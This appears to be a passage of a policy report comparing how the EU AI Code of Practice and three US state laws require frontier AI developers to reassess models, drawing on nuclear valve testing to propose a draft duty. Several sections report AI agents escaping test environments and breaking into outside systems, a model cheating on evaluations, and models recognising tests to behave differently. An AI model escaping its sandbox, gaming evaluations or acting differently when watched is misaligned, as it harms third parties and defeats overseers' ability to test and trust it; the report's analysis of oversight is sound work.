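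Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to assess and reduce the risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

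A company that signs must write a framework describing how it assesses and controls the risks of its models in general. It must also write a Model Report for each model, which works much like a safety case. In the report, the company explains why the model's risks are acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. Before releasing the model, it also lists in the report the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

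The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have "materially undermined" its explanation. The Code gives five examples. One is that a condition the company listed in advance has been met. Two more are material changes in the model's abilities, perhaps from further training or new tools, and in how people use it. The fourth is a serious incident or near miss, even if it involved a similar model from another company. The fifth is evidence that the original tests were misleading or that researchers have developed materially better ones.

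That last example covers many of the problems with AI evaluations in 2026. If an audit shows that a benchmark rejected correct answers, a company that relied on its model's low score has grounds to reassess the model, even though the model has not changed. Licensees were in the same position when friction tests showed that valves already in their plants needed more thrust than anyone had calculated.

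The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for an update. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

A company must also send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least about as safe as one that already counts as safe.

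The exception for unchanged models is a weakness because researchers can discover that an unchanged model is more dangerous than its tests indicated. The company would have to update the report once it learned of the discovery, but if it missed the discovery, the six-month deadline would not require it to check. The Code reduces this risk by requiring companies to monitor released models continuously and run simpler evaluations at trigger points they choose.

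### How current the tests must be

Before updating a Model Report, a company must repeat the full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses them using evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so it has to rerun only the tests affected by the new evidence or a change in the model.

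The evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. A company cannot assume its tests are good enough because its competitors use the same ones. Evaluators must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and give it the kinds of tools and software it is likely to have in use. For most risks, the Code treats 20 business days as the minimum appropriate time to design, run and analyse the evaluations.

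The safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and the possible failure of safeguards. Samwald and colleagues also suggest considering how accurate similar past assessments were. A company whose last three assessments proved too optimistic should then use a larger margin for the fourth. The Code gives no figures for the margin, whereas the Joint Owners' Group told licensees how much to add to a friction coefficient.

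Companies must look for outside evidence as well as respond to it. The Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases and interviews with experts. After release, a company must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version of the model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A model is exempt from this access rule if it is about as safe as an accepted one, or safer.

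If a released model's risks become unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. Withdrawal is effective for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, but the company cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded.

New evidence about one model can also affect others. A company may do less assessment work on a new model if the model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on simple, up-to-date benchmarks and the company knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. METR reasoned similarly when it extended its conclusions about GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

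Six months is a long time for a model that millions of people may be using, although the general duty to update could apply sooner. The starting point may also be weak, because a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full process. The company must only understand the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

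### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have additional duties. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Only a handful of models now exceed the threshold, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to people in those states, wherever the developer is based.

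In California, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, says that the developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification". The framework must describe how the developer will revisit and update it, so the developer largely chooses what triggers an update.

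Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that this information goes to the public, whereas the EU's rules require companies to report to regulators. Public reports let outside researchers notice a weak test, but developers are likely to leave out some sensitive details that they would give a regulator.

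Unusually, the California law provides for its own revision. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, according to the National Law Review. It must also review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. These recommendations do not change the law by themselves, so the legislature could leave an outdated definition in place for years.

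New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to review their frameworks every year and publish any material change with a justification, as Davis Polk explain. From 2028, a state office must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents and any recommended changes to the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A developer might learn from these reports that a type of test had failed elsewhere. But a yearly anonymised summary would take much longer to arrive than EPRI's error notice, which reached the Vogtle plant in three days.

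Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its rules on frameworks and transparency reports closely follow California's, but it adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither California nor New York required such audits when Illinois passed the law. The law also sets requirements for auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

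According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. An auditor could therefore flag a developer that skipped its yearly review or broke its own promise to repeat a test, but would be less likely to flag one that faithfully followed a weak framework. Similarly, TVA's staff at Browns Ferry argued that their checks met the engineering code, although those checks could not show that the valve was blocked.

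### Reviewing a document or testing the model again

Staff can review a framework thoroughly each year without running the model. They might check that the framework names the right managers, covers the right risks and describes sensible tests. They would not necessarily find out whether a model released ten months earlier would still pass those tests.

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 February 2027. The developer found that the model could complete 10 per cent of a set of dangerous hacking tasks, and its framework sets the danger threshold at 50 per cent. On 1 April, researchers publish a new harness that raises a similar model's score on those tasks from 10 to 60 per cent.

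Under the European Code, the better test method gives the developer grounds to update its Model Report. If the new evaluations take 20 business days, the developer could have results by the end of April. If the model now scores 55 per cent, the developer must restrict or withdraw it, or add safeguards that make the risk acceptable. The developer must also send the updated report, within five business days of approving it, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

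Under the three state laws, the discovery would not by itself require a new transparency report, because the developer has neither released a new model nor modified the old one. Its next framework review could be many months away, and the developer might then conclude that its procedures are sound without trying the new harness.

The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that did promise in its framework to repeat evaluations whenever a materially better method appeared would have to keep that promise. This makes a careful developer's promises legally binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

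### What the companies promise

Companies wrote such frameworks before any law required them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks describe the tests and safeguards a company intends to use as its models become more capable. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

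A company that writes its own framework can adopt a new test faster than a legislature can, but it can also relax a threshold that its model is approaching. The state laws limit this only by requiring large developers to publish and justify material changes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the European Code goes far beyond current industry practice in managing risks.

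A voluntary system also relies on the company to judge whether it has reached a threshold. Outside evaluators may disagree, as METR did over Anthropic's July models, and if the company's safeguards depend on the threshold, that disagreement can determine which ones it applies.

### The duties compared

| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
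| Trigger for reassessment | Evidence that materially undermines the case for a model's safety | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Fixed interval | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions, and a year for the framework | A year for the framework, plus yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Duty to use outside research | Yes, including better test methods | No general duty to follow new research |
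| Sharing of results between developers | Encouraged for test methods, but full reports go to the AI Office | Through public reports only |
| Duty to act on released models | Restrict, withdraw or recall them if the risk is unacceptable | Follow the developer's own framework |
| Sanction | Fines, restrictions on sale, withdrawal or recall | Fines |

None of these rules creates anything like the Joint Owners' Group. The European Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and equipment, but it also protects their commercial secrets. It requires them to consider relevant information that the AI Office sends them, so the office could warn every company about a faulty test, much as the NRC did with its information notices.

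The maximum fines differ greatly. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's limit is $1 million per violation (Fisher Phillips). New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, after an amendment cut both to a tenth of their original level (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. A single $1 million fine would be less than half an hour's revenue, and probably less than the cost of a thorough new evaluation of a frontier model.

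### How one incident led to a search of old tests

OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 9 July 2026. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software that stored program packages for the test environment. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The attack appears to have prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs for similar failures. It found the three break-ins by its Claude models. A configuration error had left the supposedly secure test environments connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and systems that required no login, so they did not need to discover new flaws. Anthropic published its findings two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

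One of the cases was from April, so evidence of the problem had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. A smaller check would probably have missed the problem. If each case came from a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the three. Anthropic could find the cases because it had kept the records. Similarly, the Joint Owners' Group could correct the friction figure for valve B22.4 because it still had the original measurements.

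Anthropic's later decision to halt external evaluations of hacking ability was about how to test models safely. Separately, the European Code requires a company to consider whether the incidents undermined the case for keeping particular models on the market. An incident with one model can be grounds for revising the report on a similar model already in use.

Outsiders may not be able to see whether a company has done this. Companies that sign the Code give the AI Office their Model Reports with only the redactions that national security laws require. They publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In the valve case, anyone can read the error notice, the licensee's report and the NRC's response.

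### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model for its own evaluations, require safeguards, impose fines, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. He adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

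Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. The office was still analysing the answers. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

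In its new questions, the Commission asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response to the incidents. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This comes close to asking whether the companies have taken the new evidence into account. However, by mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. In November, Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step, with investigations possible later.

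It is unclear how far the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt that the Act applies because of this exemption. A Commission official said it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Even if the experts are right, an escape during testing would still be evidence about similar models already on the market.

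The Commission also has few people to check what companies tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. Suppose 5 to 15 companies each send two reports a year, and for each report three people spend a month checking each of the four main risks that the Code names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each report would then take one person-year, and the unit would need 10 to 30 people for this work. It could just about manage if each company had only one model to check and the staff had no other duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, an advocacy group, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

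Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to use the Commission's full powers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

In the United States, the clearest gap concerns unreleased models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to amend the law so that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

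California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and created a public nuisance. Such general laws can cover conduct that a specific AI law misses, but they usually apply after something has gone wrong, and a court may take years to decide what the company should have done.

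### Vague duties and obsolete tests

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability. It finds that the law aligns with them only partially or vaguely, and questions whether a law based on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. The result depends partly on the choice of principles, since California's legislators did not write the law to satisfy them. Still, a developer that decides a change is not "material" can avoid the duty to publish it, and the law gives a court little help to decide whether the developer was right.

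The European Code has similar problems. Many of its triggers depend on whether a change is "material", and its tests must be "appropriate" and "state of the art". Two honest companies could read the same research paper and disagree about whether they need to reassess their models. A less careful company could wait until others had acted.

The main argument for broad wording is that a law naming particular tests would soon require bad ones. For example, a law written in 2024 might have named SWE-bench Verified as a measure of programming ability, but the benchmark's creator abandoned it in 2026. Samwald and colleagues call the search for effective safety methods "an evolving challenge", and want people to interpret the Code according to its purpose because AI is developing so quickly. The drafting chairs also wanted the AI Office to issue continuing guidance as the field changes, and to be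 able to make emergency updates to the Code in rare cases.

This is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open. The valve rule is equally broad, and at Browns Ferry the NRC could rely on it when the more specific code clause proved ambiguous. But licensees also had detailed guidance, including friction thresholds, test intervals and notices about particular errors. Developers have much less guidance, so more depends on their own judgement and on the AI Office's ability to challenge it.

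The argument is much weaker for deadlines. A deadline for deciding whether a new finding affects a released model would not go out of date when researchers invent a better test. The Code already sets deadlines elsewhere, including five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

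## How could such a duty be written for AI, and where does the comparison fail?

A duty modelled on the valve programme would add to the European Code a calculated margin for each danger, a shared body for test results, and deadlines for responding to new findings. The draft below is an inference from the valve case, although researchers have already proposed some of its parts. Any figure in it without a source is invented.

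| Part | Draft duty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | State who may use the model and with what tools, and set a danger threshold before testing | Published proposals |
| Shared results | Send results and test faults to a common body, which warns other developers | Published proposals for sharing; a body inferred from the JOG |
| Reassessment | Respond to listed events by a deadline | Published lists of events; inferred deadlines |
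| Intervals | Test again by a date that depends on severity and margin | Inferred from the JOG |
| Released models | Restrict, withdraw or safeguard a model with a negative margin, and limit the use of one that no accepted test covers | The European Code for unacceptable risks; inferred for untested ones |

### What the nuclear comparison can offer

Researchers disagree about how much AI regulators can learn from nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons. Only one of its four categories concerns domestic safety rules, and the others deal largely with weapons, rivalry between states and treaties. Critics object that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, is harder to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because it is also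 informative to find out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, because a reactor meltdown and an AI system beyond human control could both be catastrophic. But the same test rules would not necessarily work for both.

The useful part of the valve case is the procedure for discovering that a test is wrong and correcting the decisions that relied on it, which does not depend on friction. The procedure requires a measurable quantity, a limit to compare it with, and equipment that the operator can still reach, any of which an AI developer may lack.

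*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's requirements for software documents could apply to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, but not to the system itself. A regulator could therefore require a safety case to link each claim to dated evidence, even without a reliable way to certify the model.

### Safety cases that developers keep revising

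In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Engineers in that tradition start the case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues criticise research on AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

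*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says that developers will probably have to adapt a safety case after release when someone finds a new jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) or when other steps in an attack become easier. Developers could easily overlook the second change, because the model and its scores stay the same. For example, if a supplier starts selling a component that attackers once had to make themselves, a model that helps with the remaining steps becomes more dangerous.

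*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pattern for managing such changes, in which developers compare each new configuration with the previous one, rerun tests, follow incident trends and keep a way to return to the earlier version. But comparing each version only with the one before can hide a gradual change. If five updates each add 3 points to a model's score on a dangerous task, a developer might reasonably call each one minor, although the total is 15 points. Developers should also compare each update with the last version they tested in full.

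Another approach feeds measurements from a working system into the safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a form of logic that divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In the usual version, with r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

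uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

After 18 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones, belief is 0.90 and uncertainty is 0.10. Two safety violations would then reduce belief to 0.82 and raise disbelief from 0 to 0.09.

This works better for a self-driving car, whose near misses are evidence about crashes, than for a model's dangerous abilities. Millions of harmless conversations are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with the model, just as years of static tests were weak evidence of how a valve would perform in an accident. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) also doubts that traditional safety cases can provide the certainty about AI that nuclear applications need.

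Developers' promises to revise safety cases tend to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

### Conditions and thresholds

Under the draft, a developer would first state the conditions in which its model must be safe, including the users, the tools the model can access, and the skill and budget of likely attackers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems. A verifier's finding would apply only to the version, uses and conditions on record, and would not transfer automatically to a new setting.

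The developer would then set a danger threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends doing this while designing the evaluation, so that experts do not argue about the threshold once they know the score. In its example, the threshold is the ability to write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10 per cent of the time. It also recommends testing at levels close to the threshold, which can show that a model is approaching it.

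Nobody can calculate the score at which a model becomes dangerous the way engineers can calculate the thrust needed to close a valve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises making a threshold specific enough that different evaluators would reach the same verdict, though a threshold that specific could still be too high. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects thresholds to change as society adapts to AI.

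This seriously weakens the comparison, but it does not justify doing without thresholds. A developer that releases a model has already decided that the model's abilities are acceptable, and a published threshold lets others challenge that decision.

Unlike a valve, some models can also recognise a test. Evaluators could correct for this only if they knew how often it happened. The table extends the earlier example of a model that behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises but breaks its rules in 2 per cent of all tests.

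| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate of rule-breaking in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 40 per cent |

When a model often recognises behavioural tests, the best response is to rely on them less. Feakins and colleagues argue for using evidence from the whole of development, and their case is strongest here because evaluators can study what the training rewarded and how the model behaves in real use. This evidence does not produce a single number, so the draft would not let the developer of such a model claim a margin from those tests.

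### A margin that disappears

Suppose a developer sets the danger threshold on a hacking test at 80 per cent. Its model scores 60 per cent, and the developer adds 10 points in case its elicitation was weak:

margin = (threshold − score − allowance) ÷ threshold = (80 − 60 − 10) ÷ 80 = 12.5 per cent

Six weeks after the release, researchers publish a new elicitation method that adds 15 points to the scores of similar models. The developer has not yet tried it, so it provisionally adds the full 15 points:

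(80 − 60 − 15 − 10) ÷ 80 = −6.25 per cent

Keeping the 10-point allowance is the safer choice until the developer has tested the model again. The discovery suggests that the allowance was too small, and further improvements may follow. The developer might object that the allowance was meant for this kind of discovery, so adding both figures counts the same weakness twice. Without the allowance, the margin would be +6.25 per cent.

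The table shows possible outcomes, all using the new method.

| Developer's choice | Score | Allowance | Margin | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test again, with a good result | 64 | 10 | +7.5 per cent | Keep the model available, but bring the next test forward |
| Test again, with a bad result | 73 | 10 | −3.75 per cent | Restrict the model or add safeguards |
| Restrict use by removing hacking tools | 50 | 10 | +25 per cent | Offer only the restricted version |
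| Add safeguards | 45 | 25 | +12.5 per cent | Offer only the safeguarded version and watch for jailbreaks |

The allowance for the safeguarded version is larger because the model keeps its underlying ability, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak may recover most of that ability.

A new test takes at least 20 business days for most risks under the European Code, and the developer has to decide what users may do in the meantime. If the danger is severe, the draft would require the developer to switch off the riskiest tools at once, because it can easily restore them after a good result. The NRC gave licensees many months to correct weak valves, partly because shutting down reactors would have been much more disruptive.

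The developer could also restore a positive margin by raising the threshold, without changing the model. Raising it to 90 per cent would change the provisional margin from −6.25 to about +5.6 per cent. Under the draft, a developer could not raise a threshold during a reassessment unless the regulator accepted reasons unrelated to the score.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. On a test of 100 independent tasks, a score of 60 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 70 per cent, so a 10-point margin could be due to which tasks the evaluators happened to choose. With 400 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 55 to 65 per cent.

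### Sharing results between competitors

A shared body would collect scores, elicitation methods and test faults, and warn every developer whose results a finding might affect. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing and the exchange of incident reports among useful forms of cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own evaluations on the other's public models. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a voluntary information-sharing agreement, though Felstead found few public details of how it works.

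Pooling worked for valves partly because valves of the same type share materials and physics. Two AI models with similar scores may have been trained quite differently and may respond differently to the same method. Suppose three similar models gained 9, 15 and 21 points from the new method in the example. If such gains follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent prediction interval for a fourth model runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 45. Even with ten models and the same average and spread, the interval would run from a gain of about 1 point to a gain of about 29.

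Pooled results can therefore show a developer that it needs to test again, but they cannot replace the test in the way the JOG's friction data did for many valves. Models are easier to deal with in one respect, because every copy has the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training), while apparently identical valves behaved differently because of small manufacturing differences. A developer can therefore test one copy and apply the result to every copy with the same tools and settings.

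Trade secrets are a difficult obstacle. Other developers need details of the prompts and tools to use a new method, but those details may reveal how a competitor gets the best performance from its model. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding showing that American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China ran into a similar problem. Sharing complex technology required trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The shared body could announce a fault and the size of its effect, and give the details only to evaluators bound by confidentiality. It could not easily hide who had supplied a result, because there are few leading developers.

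American antitrust law is less of an obstacle to sharing than to joint action. Felstead thinks courts would probably accept most joint testing after weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement to pause development is riskier, because when competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. However, companies that paused because a law required it would not violate antitrust law. The draft would therefore have the shared body report its findings and leave any restrictions to the individual developer or the regulator.

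A law on cooperative research already gives joint ventures some antitrust protection, including from triple damages if they register. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as partial for agreements to slow development. Companies and officials disagree about whether developers need more. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption.

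Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that eased the sharing of technical information about cyber threats. The statement is a good model for notices about faulty tests, which need not mention prices or release dates.

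Companies may still hesitate because the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update. Private parties can also sue, and The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a lawsuit alleging that leading developers coordinated to slow technological progress. A law requiring companies to report test faults would protect them more firmly than informal assurances would.

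### Events and intervals

A developer would have to reassess a model after certain events, even if its next scheduled test was not yet due. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends specifying in advance which changes require new validation, such as a new model, patient population or workflow. The European Code lists broader events, including better test methods and incidents involving similar models. The draft would add deadlines of 5 business days to decide whether a finding might apply and a further 20 to complete a new test if the provisional margin is negative. If the developer decided the finding did not apply, it would have to record why.

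For the fixed intervals, the draft adapts the JOG's approach of testing valves with high risk and low margin more often. A simple formula gives the longest safe interval:

interval = margin in points ÷ expected rise in points per month

Before the new method appeared, the model in the example had a margin of 10 points. Suppose better elicitation raises the scores of unchanged models by 1 point a month on average, and by 2.5 points a month in the fastest recorded case. The developer could use the average rate for a moderate danger and retest after ten months, but for a severe danger it would use the fastest rate and retest after four.

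The draft also sets a maximum interval of six months. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require licensed verifiers to assess large developers every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. At first, developers would have few records for estimating rates of improvement, so the intervals would depend heavily on judgement, as the JOG's did. The formula also assumes steady improvement. A sudden 15-point jump would make the calculated date useless, so the listed events matter more for AI than the intervals do.

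Plants keep valves for decades, which gave the JOG time for a five-year study. An AI developer may replace a model within months, before anyone could finish such a study. But evaluators can apply what they learn about a faulty test or a better elicitation method to the next model. The draft would also cover an old model for as long as people could use it.

### Models without a reliable test, and published weights

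For some models, there will be no reliable test for a serious danger. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to disclose when no validated method exists, which is better than reporting a precise but meaningless score. METR was in roughly this position after GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests.

The draft would be stricter with such a model than the JOG was with the valves outside its programme. A developer could offer the model only to known customers, under close monitoring, for 90 days at a time. The developer would need new evidence to renew that period, much as an airline needs new evidence to fly an aircraft beyond its limit.

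This could keep a harmless model off the wider market because evaluators were slow to develop a test. The restriction should therefore apply only if there is a specific reason to suspect the danger, such as a high score on a simpler test of related skills.

Such a duty would be harder to apply to models with published weights, where the comparison with valves fails almost completely. People who have downloaded a model can remove its safeguards or train it further, and withdrawing the original would do little to stop them.

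The only real chance to control the risk is before the weights are published. The draft would have the developer test a version without safeguards and allow for several years of later improvements in elicitation. In the example, a rise of 2.5 points a month for two years would add 60 points. With the usual 10-point allowance, the developer could publish the weights only if the model scored 10 per cent or less.

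That limit may be far too strict, since elicitation is unlikely to keep improving at the fastest rate on record. It would also deprive researchers and small companies of many useful models. A developer with good evidence of slower improvement should be able to use a lower rate. Reassessment after publication would still have some value because it could warn software companies to fix the flaws that the model can exploit, even though it could not bring the weights back.

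### Who would check the results?

The regulator must be able to tell a good test from a bad one. The NRC could hire the Idaho laboratory to test valves, but AI regulators may lack both the staff and the computing power to evaluate a leading model thoroughly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act leaves companies to define much of what a proper evaluation involves. The shared body could instead keep a list of accepted methods, with the regulator's approval, and revise it without waiting for a new law.

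Independent verifiers could do much of the testing. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations qualify as verifiers, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that it does not require developers to use them. They are also wary of letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their securities to another rating agency if the first refused a top rating. Kalkar and colleagues propose instead that developers pay into a fund and a separate administrator choose the verifier.

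The fund would not by itself create more experts. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many have close professional or social ties to developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues recommend testing evaluators on practice cases disguised as real ones, as some forensic laboratories do. For AI, a regulator could have researchers train a model to conceal a harmless ability and see which verifiers find it.

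The regulator would still need to repeat some tests itself. Suppose verifiers submit 100 results a year, five of which are badly wrong. If the regulator reruns ten chosen at random, it has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five, and rerunning thirty raises the chance to 84 per cent. A small team could therefore discover that the verifiers were making serious mistakes, even if it could not find every one.

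### How much evidence should regulators need?

In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting highly committal policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry that such a standard could delay the rules that would produce the evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that weak evidence, though it can justify postponing a ban, is a reason to require registration, risk assessments and incident reports sooner.

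Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing five authors' industry affiliations. Readers should know about such affiliations, but they do not refute the argument. The two groups also disagree less than the dispute suggests, since Bommasani and colleagues supported evaluation and incident reporting too. Casper and colleagues object that Bommasani's group did not say what regulators should do about either.

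The distinction between process and substance suggests a different standard of evidence for each step of the draft. A credible report that a new method raises the scores of similar models would be enough for the regulator to require a new test. The regulator would need stronger evidence, normally a result from the model itself, to order a lasting restriction. Temporary limits to address severe dangers would require a level of evidence between these two, and the case for them depends on how quickly the developer can reverse the limits.

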